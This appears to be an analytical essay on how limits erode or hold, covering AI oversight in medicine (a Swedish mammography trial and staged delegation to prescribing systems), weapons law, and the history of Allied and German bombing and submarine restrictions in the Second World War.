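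This reasoning applies best to rivals with no authority above them, such as armies or competing AI developers in different countries. A regulator who can write a detailed rule and punish violations has less need for a line that everyone would guess. Drivers know that a speed limit of 50 is arbitrary, but it works tolerably well because the police can measure speed and the number is on a sign. A rule that physicians must review 10 percent of renewals could work the same way, provided someone counts the reviews and changing the number requires a public decision.

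A clear line can also protect the wrong thing. "A person approves every strike" is as simple as "no gas", but outsiders can check only whether a person pressed the button, not whether that person understood the target or had time to object. The approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe could defeat the purpose of such a rule without any visible violation. A defender of clear lines can answer that the rule should then specify something else that is visible, such as a minimum time for each decision or access to the underlying evidence. That helps, but people can argue a minimum time down because it is a number.

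### Norms that survive violations

*Why norms rarely die* (Percy and Sandholtz, 2022) disputes the common assumption that a norm dies when enough governments violate it. The paper examines four norms that other scholars had declared dead or dying: those against mercenaries, unrestricted submarine warfare and torture, and the norm that states should declare war before fighting. It concludes that states modified norms, replaced them, or stopped needing them because the activity they governed had changed, and that none of the four had simply disappeared.

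Percy and Sandholtz give two reasons for this resilience, which they define as a norm's ability to recover or stay viable after people violate or challenge it. First, norms belong to larger structures of rules and beliefs, so an attack on one norm leaves the rules and beliefs that support it in place. Second, compliance is a poor measure of a norm's strength, since it rises and falls while people continue to believe in the norm. A norm that seems to have disappeared in one decade can return later, perhaps in a different form.

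*How Norms Die* (2014) argues from American policy on torture and assassination that even settled norms can decay, though it accepts that they can lie dormant and revive. This position is closer to Percy and Sandholtz's than it looks. They describe American interrogators' practices in the "war on terror" as having narrowed the definition of torture and created exclusions from it. They count a norm that has changed in this way as alive, even if it no longer protects people from treatment that the old definition forbade. A limit can therefore erode badly from its original baseline while the norm behind it survives.

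A norm that survives still has value because critics can appeal to it. A government that redefines torture has conceded that torture is forbidden, and opponents can hold it to the older meaning. Percy and Sandholtz say that resilience is easier to see over a long period, but if a limit on AI takes thirty years to recover, hospitals or armies may by then be unable to work without the system.

Panke and Petersohn challenge more directly the claim that clear limits last. They argue that when a norm's challengers are stronger than its defenders, the outcome depends on how precise the norm is and how stable its surroundings are. If the surroundings change, a precise norm dies because people can't reinterpret it to fit. Vague norms in stable surroundings survive even strong challenges.

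AI changes its surroundings quickly, so on this account precise limits are unlikely to last. The rule "A physician reads each request before the renewal goes out" would break once enough clinics wanted to renew prescriptions without a physician. A vague rule such as "Clinicians remain responsible for prescribing" could survive almost any arrangement, because people can keep changing what it means. Precise limits may therefore break more often but erode less, since everyone can see when one breaks and those who want to replace it have to propose something else.

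Percy and Sandholtz's point about larger structures also suggests that limits on AI will last longer when other laws and institutions support them. Licensing, malpractice law and medical training all support the rule that a clinician must do the prescribing. A company's promise to keep a human in the loop may have no support except the company's own policy. When Utah shielded clinicians from discipline for relying on Doctronic's chatbot, it weakened one of the supports for the prescribing rule.

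### Two radiologists or one

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, because one may see a tumour that the other misses. This takes a lot of scarce labour, and radiologists still miss some tumours. Doctors diagnose some cancers, called interval cancers, between screenings, after a mammogram that seemed clear. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20 to 30 percent of these on the previous mammogram. Interval cancers tend to be aggressive, so their number is a good test of whether screening works.

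*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of an alternative to this rule. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The researchers followed the women for two years.

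| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading was acceptably close to the old method, and the researchers defined "acceptably close" in advance as no more than 20 percent more interval cancers. The AI group had 12 percent fewer, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The new method therefore passed, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. Interval cancers are so rare that, even with the 20 percent allowance, the AI group needed roughly a tenth fewer of them than the other group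 to pass in a trial of this size.

The AI group's higher detection rate, 80.5 percent against 73.8 percent, was statistically significant. However, two groups this large should by chance have had nearly the same number of cancers, and the AI group had 76 more found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra tumours would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years if screening had missed them. Finding them early may save lives if they are dangerous, or lead to needless treatment if they are not. Later screening rounds should help show which.

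An interim analysis in 2023 found that AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, about what one would expect if nearly nine in ten examinations needed one reading instead of two. Insisting on two readers regardless would use that labour to keep a rule that no longer seems to serve its purpose better than the alternative, while other patients might be waiting for those radiologists. For people who think some loosening is right, the central point is that keeping an outdated limit also harms people, though the harm is harder to see.

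The trial also shows how narrow good evidence is. It supports replacing two radiologists with one for most examinations, but it provides no evidence about removing the remaining one, and Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI. The trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography device and radiologists who were at least moderately experienced and had learned their work without the software. If they or their successors lose skill by relying on it, as Budzyń and colleagues' study of colonoscopies suggests they might, a trial lasting one screening round would not show it.

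Even good trials can gradually erode a limit if each one compares a new method only with the one before it. A large enough trial with a 20 percent allowance would pass a method that leads to 10 percent more interval cancers. Four such replacements in a row would raise the number by 46 percent. Statisticians call this biocreep. Nothing suggests that it happened in Sweden, where the AI group did better. A health service could prevent it by continuing to assign a small random share of women to two radiologists without AI, so that every later change can be compared with the original rule.

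### Expanding authority as the record grows

The mammography trial compared two fixed arrangements, but some proposals would adjust a system's authority continually. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that people should match their trust in a system to what it can do and their oversight to the task. A result that is easy to check, such as a formal mathematical proof, requires little trust. An action that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or deleting a database, requires stricter safeguards than writing a draft. The paper also warns that AI models are prone to overconfidence even when wrong, so a system's own estimate of its reliability is a poor basis for giving it more authority.

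Utah's agreement with Legion Health sets a schedule based on this idea, with review loosening once the system has met two pass marks. Those marks are useful, but a system that only just passed the second stage, with nine disagreements in 1,000, could still have a true disagreement rate of about 1.6 percent.

Rare, serious mistakes are even harder to rule out. If a system makes none in *n* independent cases, one can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. A perfect record over the 1,250 cases in Utah's two stages would therefore rule out only a rate above roughly one in 400. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, physicians would have to check about 30,000 cases without finding a serious mistake. If they checked only 5 percent of renewals, that would take 600,000 renewals. Looser review slows the collection of evidence and also lets a mistake reach more patients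 before anyone notices. A schedule for expanding a system's authority therefore needs a way to withdraw it, with the trigger written down before the first expansion.

Weapons law contains a similar argument for judging each use on its merits. Critics of autonomous weapons say governments should ban them because they can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that the duty to distinguish between the two governs how commanders use weapons. A weapon that would be unlawful in one place may be lawful in another, and the usual definition of an autonomous weapon already covers the guns that navies have used for decades to shoot down missiles. The law requires commanders to take feasible precautions and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain.

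By Schelling's argument, this approach is hard to enforce because "feasible" and "excessive" are matters of degree, and an enemy watching from outside can't easily tell when a commander has gone too far. A ban is easier to observe and enforce, but it also forbids harmless uses. The rule that best fits the evidence is often easier to stretch than a cruder one. Which rule to prefer depends on whether the greater danger is allowing bad exceptions or preventing good uses.

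Another objection to relying on evidence is that some limits have purposes that no trial measures. A trial can count interval cancers, but a rule that a judge must decide a prison sentence may exist partly so that the prisoner can hold a person responsible. An AI system could match judges on every measurable outcome and still not serve that purpose. Supporters of staged delegation can accept this and keep such decisions out of the schedule, but then someone has to say which purposes count before the measurable ones displace the rest.

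### Where the predictions differ

These explanations can all be partly right. For instance, competition might push a company into its first exception, and precedent might then stop it from going back. But the explanations lead to different predictions, which historical and recent cases can test. The most informative cases are those in which pressure fell after people had accepted an exception, or in which a limit collapsed without smaller steps before it.

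| Question | Precedent decides | Pressure decides | Clear limits last | Some loosening is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did early steps cause later ones? | Yes. Under equal pressure, later steps pass more easily. | No. Equal pressure brings equal loosening, whatever came before. | Mainly when a step crosses a recognised line. Keeping to the line strengthens it. | Only by supplying evidence. A bad result should stop the next step. |
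| Does the shape of the limit matter? | Yes. Vague wording and limits measured from current practice invite further steps. | Little. Leaders under enough pressure break clear limits too. | Yes. All-or-nothing lines outlast matters of degree. | Yes. The limit should follow measured risk, even if that makes it more complicated. |
| Do steps spread between fields? | Yes, when people in one field cite or copy another. | Only when the same pressure affects both. | Sometimes, when one broken limit casts doubt on related ones. | Only where the evidence also applies to the new field. |
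| Can lost limits return? | With difficulty, since each step becomes the new normal. | Yes, once keeping the limit is cheap again. | Schelling was unsure. Percy and Sandholtz expect many to recover, often in a changed form. | Yes, if new evidence shows harm and the old arrangement still works. |
| Can erosion be told from sound revision? | Yes, but only by going back to the baseline, since each step looks reasonable alone. | Not from the stated reasons, which may only justify what pressure required. | Yes for a clear line, since everyone can see it move. Much less so for a vague one. | Yes, if people set the test in advance and it measures the limit's purpose. |

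## How restraint on bombing cities gave way, 1939 to 1945

In September 1939, Britain, France and Germany all promised to bomb only military targets. By August 1945, British and American bombers had burned down much of urban Germany and Japan. The record of the years between is detailed enough to test the rival explanations, because it includes exceptions that leaders accepted, periods when the pressure on them eased, and one group of civilians whom the old limit still partly protected.

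### The rules before the war

The nearest thing to a law of bombing was a set of draft rules that governments never turned into a treaty. Lawyers and military advisers from the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands wrote the rules in The Hague in 1922 and 1923. *Legal technologies* (Wilke and Doutaghi, 2023) sets out their terms. Article 22 prohibited bombing to terrorise civilians. Article 24 allowed attacks only on a "military objective", such as troops, depots, arms factories or railways in military use. Far from the fighting on land, airmen were to spare even a legitimate target if they could not hit it without bombing civilians indiscriminately. Near the front, they could bomb a town if enough troops had gathered there to justify the danger to its people.

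The drafters had European wars in mind, but European airmen had already bombed places outside Europe. An Italian had dropped bombs near Tripoli in 1911, the French had bombed rebels in Morocco, and the Royal Air Force (RAF) had bombed Kabul and Jalalabad. In October 1922, two months before the talks opened, Britain formally began to police Iraq from the air. Wilke and Doutaghi searched British and American journals from 1908 to 1935 and found that writers worried about bombed civilians only when the civilians were European.

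Colonial bombing was probably not a direct precedent for bombing European cities. British leaders argued about German targets on the basis of German conduct, bombing accuracy and fear of retaliation, rather than the bombing of Iraq. But colonial operations gave the RAF a peacetime role, and Charles Portal and Arthur Harris, who later directed the bombing of Germany, had both held commands in them. These operations also made a ban on bombing harder to negotiate. Britain's 1933 draft disarmament convention would have abolished bombing from the air except for police purposes in outlying regions.

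On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Franklin Roosevelt asked governments to declare publicly that they would not bomb civilians or unfortified cities, provided their opponents followed the same rule. Germany agreed on that condition. Britain and France promised to attack only "strictly military objectives in the narrowest sense of the word". These replies set a clear limit, but either side could abandon it by deciding that the other had broken it.

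Later that month, German aircraft and artillery bombarded Warsaw until it surrendered. Estimates of civilian deaths in the siege reach 20,000 or more, though artillery caused many of them. Germany could argue that Warsaw was a defended city at the front, and even the Hague draft was permissive about bombing such cities. The British government believed that Germany had broken its promise but kept its own for another eight months.

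### Rotterdam and the Ruhr

*The Road to Total War* (Sallagar, 1969) traces how this restraint gave way. Sallagar wrote it at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, for the US Air Force, when strategists hoped that a war with the Soviet Union could stay limited. His account begins with four options that the British Chiefs of Staff set out before the war. The RAF could attack only at sea. It could attack purely military objectives, such as armed forces and their bases. It could add targets "as closely related as possible" to these, such as oil plants. Or it could "take the gloves off" and attack whatever would hurt Germany most, however many civilians died.

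In October 1939, when Britain's air force was weaker than Germany's, the British Cabinet chose to bomb only military objectives. It would consider attacking the Ruhr, Germany's crowded industrial heartland, only if Germany killed large numbers of Allied civilians from the air or invaded Belgium.

Germany invaded Belgium on 10 May 1940, the day Winston Churchill became prime minister. His government hesitated for several days over whether to bomb the Ruhr. On 14 May, German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, and reports of 30,000 casualties reached London. The next day, the Cabinet authorised attacks on industrial targets in the Ruhr, and about a hundred bombers left that night. Wang (2026), in *Understanding Optimism*, notes that only 24 of 96 crews even claimed to have found their targets.

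The reports from Rotterdam were badly wrong. The raid had killed about 980 people, and German commanders had intended it to support their troops outside the city. Because surrender talks were under way, the German general there tried to turn the bombers back with flares. The error probably affected only the date of the British decision, because the invasion of Belgium had already met the Cabinet's written condition and the Allied armies in France were collapsing.

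By the definitions used here, this was an open revision, since ministers debated the change and had named the conditions for it in advance. Sallagar still considers it the most important British step because it crossed the last clear barrier to escalation. Anyone could tell an army barracks from an oil plant, but once oil plants in towns were legitimate targets, no equally clear line separated the plant from the railway beside it, or the railway from the workers' houses. He thinks ministers did not see this and assumed they could stop whenever they chose.

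### London and Berlin

On 1 August 1940, Hitler ordered the Luftwaffe, the German air force, to defeat the RAF in preparation for an invasion of Britain, but he reserved for himself the right to order "terror attacks". On the night of 24 August, about a dozen German aircraft looking for factories and oil tanks outside London bombed the city, apparently by mistake, though the British had no way to know that. Churchill recalled that the War Cabinet was in the mood "to hit back, to raise the stakes", and the RAF bombed Berlin the next night and three more times that week.

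By 30 August, Hitler had approved an all-out assault on London. It began on 7 September, with about 300 bombers in the late afternoon and 250 more after dark. Together they killed roughly a thousand people. By the end of the year, bombing had killed 13,596 people in Greater London.

Sallagar argues that the raid on Berlin, a reprisal for an accident, mainly gave Hitler an excuse for the Blitz, although Hitler had declared that any British raid justified a hundredfold revenge. In Sallagar's view, Hitler's real difficulty was the invasion, which he had threatened loudly, doubted would work, and was running out of reasons to postpone. Destroying London offered a spectacular substitute. Sallagar admits that nobody will ever know what Hitler was thinking. He bases his case on the fact that Germany had better military options, such as continuing to attack British airfields or shipping.

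Even this assault was nominally restricted at first. Hitler told the Luftwaffe to concentrate on docks and public utilities, and wanted to save the deliberate bombing of residential areas for a final blow. But crews flying at night could not have confined their bombs to those targets.

The RAF was not immediately free to respond to the Blitz in kind. When Germany began dropping naval mines, which could not be aimed, on London by parachute, Churchill proposed dropping one on a German city for each that fell on Britain. A month later he was still pressing for this, but "one objection after another, moral and technical, obstructed it".

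### How British targets widened

In September 1940, Portal, then head of Bomber Command, wanted the bombing to aim at damaging German civilian life. Richard Peirse, the vice-chief of the Air Staff, accepted such damage only as a by-product of attacks on targets such as power stations. A few weeks later, Portal became Chief of the Air Staff and Peirse took over Bomber Command. Each then began to move towards the other's earlier view, which suggests that their jobs influenced their opinions at least as much as their principles did.

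The instructions they worked under changed often. These are the main steps in Sallagar's account:

| Date | What prompted the change | New instruction | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May 1940 | Invasion of the Low Countries, then Rotterdam | Attack oil plants and railways in the Ruhr | War Cabinet |
| 20 June 1940 | Fall of France | Add industry with looser military ties, and set fire to forests | Air Staff |
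| 30 October 1940 | The Blitz, and the difficulty of finding small targets | Attack oil in good weather; otherwise attack objectives in large towns, start fires and hinder firefighters | Air Staff |
| December 1940 | German destruction of central Coventry | Attack the centre of Mannheim in reprisal | War Cabinet |
| 15 January 1941 | Optimistic estimates of damage to German oil | Make synthetic oil plants the "sole primary aim" | War Cabinet, on the Chiefs of Staff's advice |
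| 9 July 1941 | Failure of the oil plan | Attack railways around the Ruhr, and whole cities on moonless nights | Chiefs of Staff, with Churchill's reluctant agreement |
| 14 February 1942 | Evidence of poor accuracy, and a new navigation aid | Make civilian morale the main target | Air Staff, with Churchill's support |

Small changes of wording removed much of the restraint. A draft of the October 1940 directive referred to "military" objectives in towns, but someone crossed out the adjective before the Air Staff issued the directive. The railway targets of July 1941 lay "in congested industrial areas and near concentrations of workers' dwellings", which the Air Staff listed as an advantage. Meanwhile, public statements continued to describe raids by the factories and railway yards that bombers had supposedly hit.

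Many officers believed those statements. RAF bombers flew mostly at night, because German fighters shot down too many by day, and until late 1940 the Air Staff had little evidence except the crews' own reports. Reconnaissance photographs of Mannheim after the reprisal raid showed that bombs had scattered widely despite a full moon. Two large attacks on oil plants at Gelsenkirchen that month had also done no major damage, but the Chiefs of Staff still recommended the oil plan.

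### The Butt Report and the directive of February 1942

In August 1941, David Butt, an official in the War Cabinet secretariat, reported on bombing in June and July, using photographs and operational records. He found that one in three of the aircraft that reported attacking their targets had come within five miles of them. The share was two in three over French ports, one in four over Germany, and one in ten over the hazy, heavily defended Ruhr. It was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen under a new moon. A third of the aircraft sent out did not report an attack, so only about one sortie in five came within five miles of its target, an area of more than 75 square miles.

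These figures showed that crews could not reliably hit small targets at night. The official historian Noble Frankland argued that Britain could then bomb whole towns, bomb by day, or stop bombing Germany. Daylight raids deep into Germany needed escort fighters with a longer range than Britain's had. In the interview *'Area' bombing* on WW2History.com, the historian Tami Davis Biddle gives similar reasoning, saying that cities were the only targets average crews could reliably find.

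For a few months, Britain came close to the third option. Churchill told Portal that it was "very disputable" whether bombing alone could be decisive. One raid on the Ruhr lost 21 percent of its aircraft. In November, the Air Staff ordered Bomber Command to conserve its strength until spring.

The pause ended because Archibald Sinclair, the air minister, wanted to help the Soviet Union, which was fighting most of the German army, and to use a new radio navigation aid, Gee, before Germany learned to jam it. Scientists expected jamming within six months. On 14 February 1942, the Air Staff told Bomber Command that its operations should be "focused on the morale of the enemy civil population", especially industrial workers. It did not wait for formal approval from the Chiefs of Staff or the Defence Committee. Portal then made sure crews would aim at built-up areas rather than at the dockyards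 or factories inside them. Harris, whom many remember as the author of this policy, took over Bomber Command about a week after the directive.

Hamburg suffered the full effect of this policy in July and August 1943, when incendiaries started a firestorm. WW2History.com puts the number of dead at about 50,000, which is at the high end of estimates that start at around 34,000.

### Radar bombing under the name of precision

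The US Eighth Air Force arrived in England in 1942 with a different doctrine. It bombed by day from high altitude, using a sight that let crews aim at a particular factory when they could see it. In *American Bombardment Policy against Germany, 1942–1945*, Davis used the force's orders and mission reports to find out when this practice changed.

In October 1942, the RAF distributed rules for bombing occupied countries. Crews had to identify a military objective, take reasonable care to avoid civilian deaths, and hold their bombs if an error might endanger a populated area. The RAF explained in a covering note that the rules did not apply to Germany, Italy or Japan, because the Cabinet had authorised attacks on enemy morale in response to Germany's unrestricted air warfare. The American commander, Carl Spaatz, adopted the same policy.

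Yet almost a year passed before the Eighth ordered an attack on a German city itself. On 27 September 1943, it sent bombers to attack Emden through solid cloud, with "city of Emden" as the objective. This was its first raid with radar. Only one or two aircraft carried a set, and formations of a hundred or more dropped their bombs on the markers those aircraft released. Crews could use the radar to find a city through cloud, but not a factory within it. From then until the end of the war, the Eighth averaged more than one city raid a week, with far more incendiaries than before.

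In a July 1944 memorandum, the American operations chief, Frederick Anderson, denied any intention of bombing whole areas but authorised attacks through cloud, including on railway yards in cities, when crews could not hit precise targets. The Eighth Air Force then reported far fewer city raids. Davis found that nearly all the raids it had openly recorded as attacks on cities involved more than 100 aircraft and large loads of incendiaries, and that they usually used radar. He identified 82 other raids that fit this profile, 70 of them after Anderson's memorandum. Some commanders may sincerely have aimed at the railway yards, but the raids would have been much the same for people living nearby.

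An order of October 1944 sounded stricter but loosened the limit further. It prohibited attacks on any German town that did not contain or adjoin a military objective. But railway lines, road bridges and any industrial plant counted as military objectives, and the order stated that towns large enough to show up on radar generally contained such objectives. Almost every German town of more than 50,000 people was therefore a permitted target. This was reinterpretation in the sense used here, because the rule still referred to military objectives but excluded hardly any city.

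Historians disagree about the American record. Chrimicles, in *The Paradox of Precision*, argues that the Americans remained committed to precision throughout the war. Biddle, as Wang summarises her book *Rhetoric and Reality in Air Warfare*, dates the full American switch to area bombing to 1945. Davis finds it in orders from 1943. They disagree partly about what to measure. American commanders preferred precise targets and returned to them when the sky cleared, but week after week they also approved a method they knew could not hit such targets.

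### Dresden and Tokyo

Between 13 and 15 February 1945, British bombers burned the centre of Dresden, and American bombers followed by day, aiming at the railway yards. In 2010, a commission of historians appointed by the city concluded that the raids killed no more than 25,000 people. Nazi propaganda had claimed 200,000 or more.

The bombing of Dresden led some of those responsible to reconsider. After a hostile public reaction in the United States, the American air command issued a new policy on 1 March that defined a military objective as something that "materially" aided the enemy. Davis judges the policy narrower than earlier rules. But that month the Eighth Air Force dropped more bombs than in any other month of the war and ordered four more attacks on cities. On 28 March, Churchill wrote that it was time to review the bombing of cities "simply for the sake of increasing the terror,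 though under other pretexts". The air chiefs objected, and he replaced the note with a milder one.

In the Pacific, General Curtis LeMay had taken over a bomber force whose high-altitude attacks on Japanese factories kept failing in cloud and strong winds. On the night of 9 March 1945, he sent it to bomb Tokyo from low altitude with incendiaries. Estimates of the dead run from about 80,000 to more than 100,000. An opinion article in Common Dreams describes the raid as a moral Rubicon that set a precedent for later wars. The raid was also partly a result of earlier steps, though Dresden was probably not a necessary one. The US Army had been testing incendiaries on replicas of Japanese houses since 1943, and LeMay, like the British in 1941, had a force that could not hit the targets it was built for.

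### Sallagar's explanation and its weaknesses

Sallagar's main finding is that Germany and Britain both ended up bombing cities, but by different routes. Germany escalated in three large steps: the attack in the west in May 1940, the air offensive against Britain that August, and the assault on London. Hitler made an identifiable decision each time, though Sallagar doubts that he foresaw the results. Britain made only one comparable decision, in May 1940. After that, officers solved one practical problem after another. Bombers could not survive by day, so they flew at night. They could not find factories in the dark, so they aimed at larger targets. The directive of February 1942 in effect approved what they were already doing.

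He calls this "escalation by omission". Once no firebreak remained, commanders did not have to ask the Cabinet for permission to escalate, and political leaders could avoid a choice that many of them found repugnant. The distinction between civilian deaths as a by-product and as a goal made this easier, because people could keep believing in it while the number of by-product deaths grew.

His own evidence suggests that "drift" is too mild a word for parts of this history. The War Cabinet approved the raid on the centre of Mannheim. In mid-1941, before Butt reported, the Chiefs of Staff agreed that civilian morale should become the primary target as soon as Bomber Command was large enough. Senior people repeatedly considered attacking civilians and approved some version of it, but they avoided making a single decision that compared the whole change with the promise of 1939.

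Sallagar warned that studying only one war, in which escalation happened, "imparts an unavoidable bias". A great-power war in which leaders had resisted the same pressures might have revealed causes of restraint that were absent or hidden in this one. He also relied mainly on secondary accounts, at a time when many British wartime files were still closed.

Later historians support much of his outline but are less inclined to see the process as mechanical. In Wang's summary, Richard Overy attributes the early campaign partly to Churchill's hope of a rapid knock-out blow, so ambition played a part as well as technical trouble. According to a published description of Overy's *The Bombing War*, the more bombing failed to deliver that blow, the more effort air forces put into attacking cities, which eroded the legal and moral constraints of 1939. Wang adds that British optimism was not irrational,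 given what people knew then. In an interview, Biddle emphasises the shock of the Butt Report, whereas Sallagar thinks the report gave definite form to ideas that were already developing. The Chiefs of Staff's earlier advice on morale supports Sallagar's view.

### Did the early steps cause the later ones?

One exception did not lead directly to the next, and in both air forces the timing of the change depended on when precise bombing failed. A month after the Mannheim raid on a city centre, the War Cabinet returned to attacking oil plants because it still believed that Bomber Command could hit them. The Eighth Air Force flew alongside the RAF for more than a year after February 1942 without ordering a city raid of its own. British practice had made such a raid permissible, but the Americans began only when they had a radar that could find cities and little else.

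Pressure alone does not explain the timing either. Britain was in the greatest danger between June and September 1940, when its rules were still fairly strict. By February 1942, the Soviet Union and the United States were its allies and the threat of invasion had receded. By March 1945, Germany was close to defeat. If desperation had determined the rules, they should have tightened as the danger passed. Downes's theory can account for part of this, since leaders also attack civilians to save their own soldiers' lives, but earlier steps had also changed several things by 1942. Britain had committed itself to building a large bomber force, which needed targets. The Blitz had weakened both the moral objection and the practical one, because Germany was already bombing British cities heavily. And the May 1940 decision had defined legitimate targets loosely enough that officials could keep widening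 the definition.

The steps therefore mattered mainly because they removed reasons to refuse to bomb cities. The repeated failures supplied the motive for doing so, and by the time the Butt Report appeared, few of those reasons remained. Each government also used the other's last attack to justify its own. The British treated the German bombing of Rotterdam and of London in August 1940 as deliberate, though both were at least partly mistakes.

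Occupied Europe is the nearest thing to a control group, and it shows that neither technology nor habit made the loss of restraint automatic. The same crews flew the same aircraft there in the same bad weather, but under stricter rules. After an American raid on an aircraft repair plant in Antwerp in April 1943, the Belgian government protested that the raid had killed 1,200 civilians. The British Cabinet then limited the Americans to an approved list of targets and arranged warnings for people living near them. The protection was imperfect, and much of it disappeared after the invasion of France in 1944, when the armies wanted railways and bridges attacked. But it lasted far longer than the limit on bombing Germans, largely because exiled governments in London could complain and the Allies needed their goodwill.

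At some points, there was little chance of stopping the escalation. After the invasion of Belgium, any British government would probably have attacked the Ruhr. If Britain had ignored the stray bombs on London in August 1940, Hitler would have lost an excuse to bomb the city, but Sallagar thinks he would have done so anyway.

In the winter of 1941, by contrast, Bomber Command was already under orders to hold back, the Butt Report had discredited its claims, and the Navy badly wanted long-range aircraft to protect Atlantic convoys. Eleven days after the February directive, the minister Stafford Cripps told the House of Commons that the government was reviewing whether the bomber programme was still the best use of its resources. The scientific adviser Lord Cherwell calculated that bombing could make a third of Germans homeless, but the scientist Henry Tizard replied that Bomber Command could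 not reach the necessary strength for another two years. The government asked a judge, John Singleton, to estimate what bombing could achieve, but he reached no firm conclusion.

Harris sent 1,046 aircraft, including trainers and reserves, to bomb Cologne on 30 May 1942. They destroyed more than 3,000 houses, left 45,000 people homeless and killed nearly 500. Harris later wrote that without this raid Britain would never have had "a real bomber offensive". The raid showed that a large enough force could burn a city, and it revived Churchill's enthusiasm for bombing, although it had not shown that burning cities would win the war.

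## Why some wartime limits held, one collapsed quickly and one was rebuilt

Between the world wars, governments condemned bombing, submarine attacks on merchant ships and poison gas as inhumane. In September 1939, Britain and Germany both said they would observe limits on all three. The submarine limit collapsed within weeks and the bombing limit within a year, but neither country ever attacked the other with gas. The leaders, the war and the stakes were the same in each case, so the different outcomes probably came from the limits themselves or from the forces that had to observe them.

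### Accidents that started something and accidents that didn't

Forces breached all three limits by accident, but only some of the accidents led to escalation. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) compares four theories of why. The first, Clausewitz's idea of friction, the confusion and bad luck of war, implies that accidents are random and that escalation is most likely where fighting is most confused. The second, the "security dilemma", implies that an accident is dangerous when striking first brings a large advantage, because each side fears that the other is about to strike. According to the third, standard organisation theory, armed forces want freedom of action and will push to use whatever they have trained to use.

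Legro's own theory concerns military culture, meaning a service's shared beliefs about the right way to win. He argues that if an accident involves a weapon that suits those beliefs, officers blame the enemy, publicise the accident and urge a reply in kind. If the weapon doesn't suit them, officers suppress the reports, accept innocent explanations and try to reassure the other side. Legro applied all four theories to seven British and German outcomes. His own fits all seven, standard organisation theory fits three, and the other two theories fit two each.

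That score is weaker evidence than the individual cases. One scholar judged both what each service believed and what happened, already knowing the outcomes, and several of the seven come from the same decisions seen from opposite sides.

British bombers hit Mönchengladbach on the night of 11 May 1940, before the Cabinet had approved such raids, and Germany did not immediately retaliate. Hitler reportedly assumed that someone had acted rashly. But when stray German bombs killed four people in London that August, Britain attacked Berlin the next night. Legro shows that Churchill had asked about bombing Berlin in July and had given 1 September as a planning date, so the accident gave him an occasion for a raid he was already considering. Before the war, Churchill had doubted that bombing civilians could win it. By the summer of 1940, RAF bombing was almost his only means of attacking Germany,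 and the RAF was giving him optimistic reports of the damage to German morale.

Yet Churchill had also opposed unrestricted bombing on 7 May because Germany had the stronger air force, a reason unrelated to culture. Although the German air force's beliefs centred on supporting the army, it was bombing London heavily within two weeks of the raid on Berlin because Hitler ordered it to. Culture may explain why one side excused an accident and the other did not, but it explains much less about what leaders did once they had decided to escalate. Legro leaves that question mostly to a separate book.

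### Submarines: a precise rule that lasted six weeks

The submarine limit had the most precise wording of the three. In 1930, and again in 1936, the major naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant or passenger ship without first moving its passengers and crew to safety. To do that, a submarine had to surface, where a small gun or an aircraft could destroy it. Hitler ordered his captains to comply because unrestricted submarine attacks had helped bring the United States into the First World War, and he hoped to avoid a repeat.

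On 3 September 1939, hours after Britain declared war, a German submarine captain named Lemp torpedoed the liner *Athenia* north-west of Ireland, killing 112 people. Lemp said he had mistaken it for an armed cruiser. Legro doubts that the confusion of war explains the mistake, because the evening was clear and Lemp had come within about 800 yards. He points instead to Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines and had trained his crews to attack trade aggressively. Captains received instructions on the legal procedure only on the eve of war. When the news reached Berlin, Hitler and the head of the navy were sure that no German submarine was responsible, but Dönitz suspected that one was.

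The Royal Navy regarded the submarine as a weaker power's weapon and trained its own crews mainly to hunt warships. In its first submarine accident, a week into the war, one British submarine sank another. In December 1939, the submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* at 2,000 yards, surfaced and ordered it to stop, but a German aircraft drove *Salmon* away. *Salmon*'s captain reported that he had considered himself bound by international law, though he could lawfully have sunk the *Bremen* because it was carrying troops.

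Britain took the sinking of the *Athenia* for a deliberate attack and adopted defensive measures, some of which broke the spirit of the rules. German submariners then cited these measures when they asked for the restrictions on them to be lifted. In late September, they gained permission to sink merchant ships that used their radios after being ordered to stop. This permission expanded in early October to ships sailing without lights and then to armed ships, and by the middle of the month to almost any enemy merchant ship except a passenger liner. In a September memorandum, a naval staff officer had proposed "silent approval" for attacks on darkened ships, provided that captains recorded that they had mistaken the ships for warships. Dönitz later testified that the navy never issued such an order.

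Each exception was slightly larger than the last, but together they were probably a way of carrying out a policy that the navy already favoured while Hitler still worried about neutral opinion. Dönitz had wanted a campaign against trade from the beginning, and six weeks is too short for anyone to have forgotten the baseline. A series of small steps can therefore be a deliberate tactic as well as a gradual erosion that nobody intended.

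Another possible explanation, simpler than Legro's, is that the rule hampered Germany far more than it did Britain. The British surface fleet had already driven most German merchant ships off the seas, so British submarines had little to gain from attacking them without warning. Britain dropped its own restrictions in the spring of 1940, when German ships were supplying the invasion of Norway and offered better targets.

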